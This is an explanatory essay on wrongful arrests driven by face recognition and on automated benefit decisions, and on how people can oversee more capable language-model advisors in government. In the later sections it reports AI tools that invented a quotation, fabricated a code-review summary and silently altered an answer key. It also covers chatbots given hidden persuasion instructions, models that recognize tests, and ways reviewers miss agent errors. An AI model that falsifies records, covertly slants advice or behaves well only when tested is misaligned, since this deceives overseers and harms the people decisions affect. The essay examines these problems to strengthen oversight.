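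Settlements pay people sooner than a trial would, and without the risk of losing, but they also let police avoid a ruling. The Jefferson Parish sheriff's office admitted no fault when it paid Reid. Its deputy chief had reminded commanders in a January 2023 memo, soon after the arrest, that a match needs supporting evidence, but the settlement did not establish that the Constitution requires this. As of December 2024, the ACLU knew of no court that had ruled, with all the evidence in front of it, on a lineup built around a face search. The suits by Williams, Oliver and Parks had all settled after the two sides exchanged evidence.

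The lack of rulings matters because of qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts. If every strong case settles, there is no such precedent, and the next officer can argue that the right was not clearly established.

### Why Woodruff lost

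The ACLU expected Woodruff's lawsuit to produce the missing ruling. It did not, largely because of what her own lawyer chose to argue.

An officer who arrests someone on a warrant that a magistrate approved normally has a complete defense. Woodruff could overcome it by showing either that the affidavit, as written, did not establish probable cause or that Oliver had deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate about a material fact.

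Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have shown Oliver that Woodruff was pregnant. Levy answered that a court reviewing an affidavit considers only what is written in it, not what else Oliver might have done. As Levy read the law, Oliver had no duty to investigate further when she knew of nothing that pointed to Woodruff's innocence.

Land also named three facts that the affidavit left out. The first was that the lineup photo was eight years old (Levy calls it a 2015 mugshot, but other accounts call it a driver's license photo). Another detective had chosen it, and Land had no evidence that Oliver knew its age. The second was Woodruff's pregnancy, which Oliver did not know about. The third was that a criminal record Oliver had seen mentioned a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, and Oliver had seen no tattoo in the video. Levy decided that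 this was not important enough, because the record did not give the tattoo's size or exact position and the camera might have missed it. She wrote that leaving it out might have been negligent, but that Woodruff had to prove recklessness.

Land did not include what may have been the best clue. The day before the lineup, police had arrested a man driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the female suspect, called her "Trinidad Trinity", and said they were Facebook friends. The victim had also said her name was Trinidad. So the police had the name from two people, neither of whom got it from the software, and could have looked for her on Facebook.

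The ACLU argued in its brief that the software had tainted the lineup, so the victim's choice could not establish probable cause. Woodruff said on the record that she was not adopting this argument. Courts normally decide only the arguments the parties raise, so Levy left the question open. Levy still spent several pages on it and found the ACLU's points compelling. The probe image was a poor security camera still of a woman whose hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Detroit had nearly conceded the point about lineups in August 2023, when a speaker at the police chief's public briefing on the lawsuit acknowledged that a lookalike could "taint the photo lineup".

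Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, since nobody had cited a case that would have warned her against relying on face recognition in this way. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Detroit had offered to settle before the decision and that Land planned to appeal.

The ruling is a fair application of existing law, but it gives police a bad incentive. Oliver's strongest defense was that she did not know about the pregnancy, and she didn't know because she had not checked. A detective who investigates more before seeking a warrant will find more facts he must disclose.

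Dillon may do better under the same test. According to his complaint, O'Connell knew of strong evidence against the match and kept it out of the affidavit. A jury could decide whether that was reckless without understanding face recognition.

### Osorio and the limits of an uncorroborated match

In November 2026, Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against Ryan Kilmer, the Kentucky detective who arrested him over a bad check. ID Tech reports that Meredith read the Constitution as forbidding arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. He also refused Kilmer immunity at this stage.

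Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case is at an early stage. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's account is true, so Kilmer could still win if he had other evidence. In Woodruff's case, Levy had both sides' testimony and documents.

Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal appeals circuit, so the two judges work under the same precedents. Kilmer had argued, much as Levy suggested in her footnote, that no clearly established law covered what he did. Meredith's decision fits better with the broader view that every officer already knows an arrest requires probable cause and should not need a separate case for each new kind of weak evidence.

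The facts of the two cases also differ, so both rulings could be right. Osorio says that nothing supported the match. In Woodruff's case, the victim had picked her from a lineup. Most of the known wrongful arrests resemble hers, and detectives in those cases will say that they corroborated the match. Meredith's ruling would help Dillon only if a court also accepts that a witness who picks the software's lookalike adds little support for the match, a point Woodruff's lawyer declined to raise.

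Officers in the circuit now have some warning, because courts there may consider the circuit's trial court decisions when deciding whether a right was clearly established. But one early ruling by a trial judge is weak precedent and doesn't bind other judges.

### Whom a lawsuit can reach

A city is liable under Section 1983 for a violation by its officers only if the plaintiff shows that the city's own policy or custom caused it. Detroit filed a motion arguing that Michael Oliver had not proved any such custom, but according to Kamani, the city withdrew it before settling.

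Minnesota Lawyer (2023) describes how the rule defeated part of a lawsuit over Hennepin County's face recognition program. The plaintiff was a man named Perryman, whose arrest does not appear on the ACLU's list. The county's training manual said that staff must not use the software to positively identify anyone, and the court decided that one employee's breach of the manual did not amount to a plan to break the rules. The court also found that Perryman's arrest, "a single isolated incident", did not prove a custom. A policy that treats matches only as leads can therefore protect the government that wrote it, even if officers ignore it. In Osorio's suit, a similar policy counts against the detective, because it shows what he should have known.

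A plaintiff can also argue that a city failed to train its officers. The ACLU (2024) made this argument against Woodbridge, New Jersey, in support of Parks. According to Burt (2026), training is also the main issue in the Reno police's liability for Killinger's arrest. The Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which usually means proving a pattern of similar violations. Dillon's lawyers list wrongful arrests across the country to show that police had notice, but a court may want earlier cases from the same department. Richardson's arrest by the Jacksonville sheriff came after Dillon's, so it can't show that the sheriff had been warned.

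Dillon's suit names two officers personally as well as their agencies, and according to the ACLU of Florida, he wants policy changes as well as money. He has not sued the prosecutors, whom Jacksonville Beach police blamed for the warrant. The Supreme Court has given prosecutors absolute immunity for the decision to charge someone, so police who blame them are pointing the victim to people he can't sue.

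The vendor is also hard to hold liable. Section 1983 applies to people who use government authority, and a company that sells software generally does not. A product liability claim would have to show a defect, but a face search that returns an innocent lookalike has worked as designed. The contracts also put the responsibility on the buyer. The Washington Post found that Clearview's agreements with several departments say its product is not "a single-source system for establishing the identity of an individual". This division of responsibility is defensible for a product that returns a list of candidates, but it would be less so for one that presented a single name as an answer.

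People who plead guilty can't win these lawsuits unless their convictions are set aside. A claim for malicious prosecution requires that the criminal case ended in the plaintiff's favor. Under the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Heck v. Humphrey*, a convicted person also can't sue for damages on grounds that would imply the conviction was wrong, unless a court or governor has first set it aside. Arteaga would have to undo his guilty plea before he could sue for damages over his years in jail.

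Victims may also miss the deadline to sue, which states often set at two or three years. Kimberlee Williams's case took longer than that to become public. Courts sometimes count the time from a later date for people who could not have known that they had a claim, but a victim who learns about the software late would first have to convince the court that this exception applies.

### Benefit cuts in Idaho and fraud findings in Michigan

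Agencies that decide on benefits usually have to tell people about a decision and let them appeal, but police do not have to do either before an arrest. Two older cases show how well these rights protect people when a formula makes the decision.

Around 2011, Idaho's health department began cutting the Medicaid budgets that paid for the care of many adults with developmental disabilities. The department set the amounts with a formula in a spreadsheet, but its notices didn't include an explanation of how it had calculated them. When lawyers from the ACLU of Idaho asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret. A federal judge made the state hand it over. The lawyers' experts then found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records as faulty and built the formula from the rest.

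In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action covering about 4,000 people, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their right to due process. He also found fault with the appeals system and required the state to make sure that participants had someone suitable to help them. The ruling came more than four years after the suit began in January 2012, although an early court order protected many of the plaintiffs from cuts in the meantime.

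The Idaho plaintiffs succeeded at the steps where people arrested after a face search usually fail. They knew a formula had cut their budgets because they were notified of the cut by letter. They got the record by court order and had experts to read it. Because the same formula applied to everyone, one lawsuit could challenge it for the whole group. A single person appealing a budget would probably have argued about his own needs and never seen the spreadsheet.

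Michigan's unemployment agency did more damage with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013 to compare workers' claims with their employers' records and flag differences as possible fraud. MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any human decision. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

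The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 findings that the system had made on its own and reversed 93 percent of them. Few of the known face recognition cases have such a clear measure of error. People had the right to appeal throughout, but it was of little use to those who had not seen the questionnaire or the decision.

Compensation took much longer. Workers sued the agency in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that they had sued too late, ruling that the time limit ran from when the state took their money, not from when it sent the notices. In 2022 the same court allowed them to seek damages under the state constitution. A $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began.

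In a separate federal suit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, workers also sued companies that had worked on the system. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan and Kentucky refused to give agency staff immunity at an early stage. The right to notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property was already well established, so the court did not need an earlier case about fraud-detection software. Osorio's lawyers can make the same kind of argument about probable cause.

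### Rights to an explanation and an appeal

Newer rules try to give people these rights without a lawsuit. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organization to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain clearly what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

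This would have given Dillon more than he got from the Jacksonville Beach police, but less than New Jersey prosecutors owe Miles. An explanation that "software suggested you and a witness confirmed it" might satisfy the Act without revealing the other candidates. National law can also restrict the right. The right depends on the Act's category of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules on those systems, so it is doubtful whether anybody can rely on the right yet.

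The closest thing in current law to a remedy for automation bias is the EU's general data protection law, which already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign the final letter.

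In February 2025 the same court ruled for an Austrian customer after a phone company refused her a ten-euro-a-month contract because of a credit check. She was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against her rights. The Idaho plaintiffs also needed a judge to overcome a trade secret claim. The general law doesn't cover police investigations, which fall under a separate, weaker directive.

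In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The appeal must not burden those people unnecessarily. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

The memo does not apply to state or local police, so it would not have helped anyone in the table of lawsuits. It also protects people only if the agency recognizes a use as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An official who uses ChatGPT informally, as Fox did with the humanities grants, is unlikely to fill in the form that triggers the appeal. The grantees had to go to court, and the ruling came thirteen months after the cancellations.

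There is little evidence of how often people use the American right to appeal. Agencies do not have to report how many people appeal or how many win, though both numbers would be useful. If half of all appeals succeed, the system is probably making many mistakes about people who never appealed. If nobody appeals, the decisions may be good, or the notices may be as easy to miss as Michigan's questionnaires.

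### Reviewing past cases without a complaint

Michigan identified its false fraud findings by reviewing past files, including those of people who had never objected. Detroit agreed to a similar review of its face recognition cases. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (ACLU, 2024) in Williams's case gave the police department's civil rights division 180 days to audit past cases. For each one, the auditors had to establish whether police had used a lineup and whether they had an independent basis for the arrest, such as an outstanding warrant.

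These are the right questions, because an auditor can answer them from the file without deciding whether the person was guilty. But the department that made the arrests also judges them, and it may be generous about what counts as independent. The audit helps a person with a conviction only if the prosecutor acts on it. Since Detroit need not publish the results, outsiders may never learn whether any convictions were overturned.

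Miami's prosecutors had a similar opportunity when The Washington Post gave them its findings on 186 arrests. Rundle, the county's top prosecutor, agreed that police "cannot rely on this for probable cause alone". But her office told the paper it could not commit to reviewing all the cases. Kathleen Hoague, her chief assistant, wrote that it was "more important for us to work on a policy moving forward".

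A new policy does not help people who have already been convicted, but reviewing the 186 cases would be manageable. If each case took a full day, one lawyer could finish in about nine months, and most would probably take much less. The reviewer could set aside within minutes any case in which police already knew the suspect before the search. Others will include evidence such as fingerprints, stolen goods, or a confession with details only the culprit knew. The reviewer could begin with the more than fifty convictions, giving priority to people who are still in prison or who pleaded guilty after a lineup.

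Prosecutors can reasonably worry that a review will reopen sound convictions and distress victims. They can limit this by contacting the defense only when the file shows no evidence independent of the match. The public defender could also do the review if police shared the search records. For a person who pleaded guilty without knowing about the software, such a review may be the only way anyone will ever examine the match.

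## What changes when the AI advisor is more capable

A face search works only from a picture, while a capable language model can read an entire case file, compare the statements in it and draft the warrant affidavit. It could catch mistakes that no face matcher could, including some of those that put Robert Dillon in jail. But the model's own mistakes will be harder for officials to catch.

### What a model could have found in Dillon's file

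Before O'Connell asked for a warrant, a language model with access to his notes could have listed the reasons to doubt the match, including that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and that a plate search had found neither of Dillon's vehicles. A model can write such a list in about a minute, and a police force could ask for one with every warrant request.

The list would have left out Dillon's phone call with O'Connell, because a model can only compare the statements it receives and, according to the ACLU, the call never went into the file.

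Tests on other kinds of documents point to the same strength and the same gap. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so a detective using such a system might get a long list in which few items matter.

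AI checkers of clinical notes are also poor at detecting omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Five kinds of fix, such as rewording the instructions or letting the checker vote several times, did not make this detection usable. In a study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also did poorly, catching only a quarter to a third of the errors, though they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

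A checklist can help when somebody has already written down what a file must contain. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits, 56 percent of which left out facts that an adjudicator would need. Four AI platforms received the relevant law and the state's guidance, but on average they held back from deciding in only 15 percent of these incomplete cases.

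The researchers then made the software list the facts the law requires and mark which ones the claim supplied. A separate step reviewed that list before any decision. Accuracy rose to 89 percent on both complete and incomplete cases. The test cases were constructed by removing facts, and real files have messier gaps. The method may have worked in Colorado because the state had a detailed guide to draw the checklist from. Most police departments have no comparable list for a face recognition case, though Detroit's forms would be a good start.

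Models may also be less easily swayed by things that should not matter. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o versions of a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent regardless of sympathy, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), found no invented material or logical errors in GPT's legal reasoning. But in both experiments the model worked from facts that someone had prepared, and the problem in Dillon's case was with the facts.

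### Advice that improved official decisions

The best evidence that AI advice can improve government decisions comes from a Swiss trial of about 2,000 refugee cases from 2020 to 2023, reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). A placement officer saw one recommended canton for each case and could accept or refuse it. For half the cases, software called GeoMatch chose the canton where it predicted the best employment overall, within the national quotas. For the other half, the computer drew a canton at random within the same quotas, much as the normal procedure does. The officers did not know which kind of recommendation they were seeing.

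Over their first three years, adults in the randomly placed cases had a job in 22.3 percent of months. GeoMatch raised that by 2.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval just above zero to 4.3). At the three-year mark, 47.7 percent of cases in the comparison group had a working adult, and the share was 5.2 points higher with GeoMatch. Refugees placed in 2020 and 2021 gained little, probably because the pandemic had changed the job market the model had learned from, but those placed in 2022 and 2023 gained 3.9 points.

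The officers followed 97 percent of the recommendations. Even if all the recommendations they refused had been randomly drawn cantons, they would have accepted about 94 percent of the random ones. The benefit therefore came from GeoMatch, and the officers' approval would have done little to stop a bad recommendation. They had few reasons to refuse, since the usual procedure also ignores job prospects. The migration office could see the benefit only because it had a comparison group and later checked who had found work.

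Officials do override software in other settings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk score 70 percent of the time. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts the algorithm didn't have, such as homelessness.

GeoMatch and the risk scores are prediction models that return a recommendation or a number. A language model also gives arguments for its recommendation, and the Swiss trial cannot show how officers would have treated a bad choice of canton if it had come with persuasive arguments.

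### Rarer errors and less checking

Let p be the chance that the advisor is wrong, and q the chance that a reviewer catches the error. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

p × (1 − q).

Suppose a better model cuts the share of wrong advice from 10 percent to 1 percent, but reviewers relax so much that the share of errors they catch falls from 70 percent to 30 percent. The share of wrong decisions falls from 3 in 100 to 0.7 in 100, so a better advisor can help people on average even if it makes its reviewers careless. But when the advisor does make an error, the reviewer is much less likely to notice, and the person affected will have more trouble convincing anyone that the advisor was wrong.

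*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) explains why checking declines as AI errors become rarer. Suppose an agency pays a reviewer a reward R for each correct answer. Careful checking then earns the reviewer an extra p × q × R per case on average, where p is the AI's error rate and q is the chance that checking catches an error. If errors become ten times rarer, the reward has to be ten times larger to justify the same effort. Yin, Su and Li prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the cost of motivating careful checking grows without limit as p approaches zero. Agencies rarely pay officials by the correct answer, but a caseworker who reads a hundred files to find one mistake will still look slower than a colleague who doesn't read them.

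People can also fail to notice when a reliable AI advisor becomes unreliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds with AI advice. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then let its accuracy fall from 90 percent in the first ten sounds to 60, 50 and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent, and only six reported noticing the AI's decline.

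Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, a common remedy for automation bias, but it didn't help. In the last block, their final answers were right 52 percent of the time, against 65 percent for physicians who saw the advice from the start. Their first answers were about as good as before, so they must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. A system in real use would rarely collapse this fast, but a slower decline would be harder to notice.

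People are much better at judging which AI advice to follow when they learn the right answer soon afterwards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent. Officials often work without feedback. A detective may not learn for months that a match was false, and a caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit may never hear about it.

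### Persuasive advice

Face recognition software gives a similarity score without an argument, but a language model can argue for its answer at length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text chats about British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

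The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor judges of accuracy, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up.

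These results apply only partly to officials. The participants were giving opinions on policy, with no file to consult and no duty to get the answer right. The AI was also following instructions to persuade them, which an agency would not normally give. But language models tend to write long answers full of specific claims even without such instructions, and a busy official can't check 37 of them. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but that would be too late to protect someone whose warrant a judge signs the same afternoon.

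Covert persuasion had a much weaker effect than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single open conversation on the subject.

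Much of the weakness came from lack of opportunity. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and four in ten users never saw the subject mentioned. An official who asks for advice on a case gives the model that opportunity every time. Users who did see the argument also changed their views far less than those who had the open conversation, probably because the chatbot made its point in only a few sentences. A hidden slant would therefore probably do little through passing remarks, but it could do much more in a full written recommendation. Auditors could also detect such a slant, as Velez and colleagues point out, by sending the same questions to a model over time and comparing the answers.

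Telling readers that AI wrote something is weak protection. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author did not change how persuasive the policy messages were, although most participants believed the labels.

### Reasons that may not explain the answer

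When an official explains a decision, a lawyer can ask whether the reasons are the real ones. That question is harder to answer with a language model, because it can write a good case for almost any conclusion. The chatbot in the basic income experiment gave users sensible arguments, but it did so because of an instruction they could not see. Jones and colleagues had their chatbots defend answers that the researchers had picked in advance. Both experiments show that a reader can't tell from the quality of a model's reasons whether they are the real ones. Because the setups were deliberate, they don't show how often a model's stated reasons differ from the real ones in ordinary use.

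*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested what an AI assistant should show people. Online raters judged the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, and the analysis covered the 280 on which the assistant's confidence was lowest. The assistant alone was right on about 60 percent of these, and raters without help were right on 69.3 percent. Raters who saw only the assistant's search results and quotations from web pages were right on 73.3 percent. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict brought no clear gain overall, and on sentences the assistant got wrong, it made raters less accurate than those without help.

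In another version, raters saw the assistant's full argument for each answer. They no longer followed its mistakes, but they did no better than raters who worked alone. An agency could copy the most successful version by letting the model find and quote the documents while the official reaches the verdict. Police could do the same with a case file, but the raters were members of the public checking facts, and judging probable cause is less clear-cut.

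### One model in many agencies

Officials in different places make different mistakes, so a lawyer or journalist can look for errors by comparing their decisions. Suppose 50 agencies use separate advisors, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting a certain kind of claim wrong. There is about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99^50) that at least one agency gets such claims wrong, but the others will usually get them right. If all 50 use the same model, there is a 1 percent chance that they all get such claims wrong and a 99 percent chance that none does. The expected number of mistaken agencies is the same, but comparing agencies would no longer reveal the mistake.

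*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) conjectures that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's. The Colorado test suggests what this could look like. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an ordinary prompt, declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 cases that lacked the facts to decide. Other models made different mistakes. If a state had relied on Sonnet in this way, the state's errors would have leaned consistently toward refusing people. An agency could test a model for this tendency before using it, but models increasingly recognize tests, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

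### When the advisor writes the file

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual ways to supervise AI assume that software produces an output and a person receives it. Agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, can search databases, summarize interviews and draft the report. If an agent summarized the McDonald's manager's interview and left out that the man was a regular, a supervisor could read the whole file carefully and find nothing that contradicted the recommendation, because the same system had written both.

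AI tools sometimes corrupt files unprompted. During the research for *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of confident mistakes by language models, AI tools used for coding and analysis invented a quotation, fabricated the summary of a code review and silently altered an answer key. The researchers found each problem by checking by hand, but they were looking for this kind of error, and few caseworkers are.

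People who read a record of an AI agent's steps can still miss small but important errors, as the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found. A display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault.

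### How the four controls hold up

The table assesses each control for an advisor that reads the file, writes reasons and serves many agencies. The entries are judgments based on this evidence and on the arrest and agency cases, not results from a trial that compared the controls.

| Control | What holds | What needs changing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Checking a claim against a source that existed before the model's answer | Somebody other than the advisor must collect the evidence, and officials should see it before any verdict | A second answer from the same model, or a check against a file the model wrote |
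| Decision record | The saved question and answer show what the official read | The log must cover every document the model opened and every step it took | Treating the model's stated reasons as an account of how it reached its answer |
| Disclosure | People learn that there is an AI output to ask for | The notice should include the question, the answer and the evidence against it | A bare label saying that AI helped |
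| Contestability | A person with facts of their own, such as an alibi, can still overturn a decision | One successful appeal should start a search for the same error in other cases | An appeal that a second official decides with the same advisor |

### Logs written outside the model

An agency can ask a model to describe what it did, but that description may also be wrong. The software that passes requests to the model should instead log the model's actions somewhere the model cannot edit. The altered answer key is the best argument for this, because a person can find an unreported change only by comparing the file with an untouched copy.

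Storing the logs is cheap, and most of the cost is in protecting the personal information in them and paying somebody to read them. Keeping a log outside the model is a standard idea in computing, but its value as a control on agency decisions is untested. The log would show which documents the model opened, but not how it interpreted them. A reviewer may also miss a small error in a long log as easily as people did in the user studies.

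### A required list of contrary evidence

The field for contrary evidence in a decision record could become a full list, with a written answer to each item before an official acts on advice against someone. A model could write the first draft, but the model should come from a different company than the advisor, since Litvak found that different systems caught different errors. In the Colorado experiment, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89 to 70 percent without the separate review step.

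The list would take a few minutes for a simple case and perhaps an hour for a warrant request. It could be too long, since a cautious model may object to everything. When Afane and colleagues simply told GPT 5.2 to hold back if facts were missing, it did much better on incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85 to 68 percent. Officials who see ten trivial objections in every file will start to answer them with stock phrases. The list can also leave out whatever the investigator left out, so the person under suspicion should have a chance to add to it unless a warning would ruin the case. O'Connell had already phoned Dillon and could have asked him for anything that would rule him out. This proposal has not been tested in police work.

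### Deciding a sample of cases again

An agency could give a random sample of its cases to officials who have not seen the advice, and compare their decisions with the originals. This is safer than asking one official to decide before seeing the advice, because that official may then abandon a correct answer, as the physicians did. The evidence on deciding first is mixed, however. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which studies a face matching task, cites earlier studies in which deciding first reduced overreliance.

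If an agency decides 10,000 claims a year and repeats 300 of them at two hours each, the repeats take 600 hours, about a third of one employee's year. If the advisor causes a wrong decision in one case in 100, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If it causes one in 1,000, the chance falls to 26 percent, so the method works best for common errors and for a consistent bias like Sonnet's.

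Two officials can also disagree when no AI is involved, so the agency would need to have two people separately decide some cases without advice to learn how much disagreement is normal. The second official must also work from the original documents, since a summary by the advisor would carry its mistakes into both decisions.

The officials doing this work need to stay good at it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a formula for the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skills,

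γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from dealing with its failures, and γ is how fast they lose skill while it does the work. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50 percent when the AI fails one time in ten and 91 percent when it fails one time in 100. This is theory, and no agency would buy an advisor in order to do nine-tenths of the work by hand. A small permanent team that never uses the advisor would be more realistic. The Swiss trial is the closest thing to a test, since its comparison group made the benefit measurable, but deciding cases again as a routine check on a language model remains an untested proposal.

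### Planting errors

To counter declining vigilance, Yin and colleagues propose that the agency plant known errors in a fraction of the cases and reward reviewers who catch them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the agency plants, so it no longer shrinks as the advisor improves. Their proof and experiments concern people who label data for pay, and the method is untested in agencies. Other research supports the idea indirectly. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites findings that people check an automated aid's advice more after seeing it make mistakes, and a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

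Planting errors takes up reviewers' time and may make them resent the agency. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors and check everything else less carefully. The worst failure would be a planted error that goes unnoticed and harms a real person, so agencies should plant errors only in copies of closed cases, mixed into the ordinary queue.

### Reporting reversed decisions

Agencies could publish how many AI-advised decisions they or a court later reversed, and why. Counting reversals takes little work if the decision record already includes the outcome. The figures would also give officials the feedback that participants in the Jones experiment needed before they could tell a good advisor from a bad one, although feedback that arrives months later will probably teach less than immediate feedback. Whether reporting reversals would improve officials' use of AI is untested.

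Agencies should publish the number of appeals alongside the number of reversals. These figures would still leave out mistakes in a person's favor, since people do not appeal benefits they should not have received. Managers who dislike a high number may also quietly settle cases before they are counted, or become reluctant to reverse decisions.

The reasons for reversals would be more useful than the totals. If a claimant wins because the model misread a rule about part-time work, the agency can search its logs for every other claim involving that rule, and any other agency that uses the model can do the same. Michigan reviewed its automated fraud findings only after they had harmed people. An agency that checks all similar cases after the first reversal could stop the harm much earlier.
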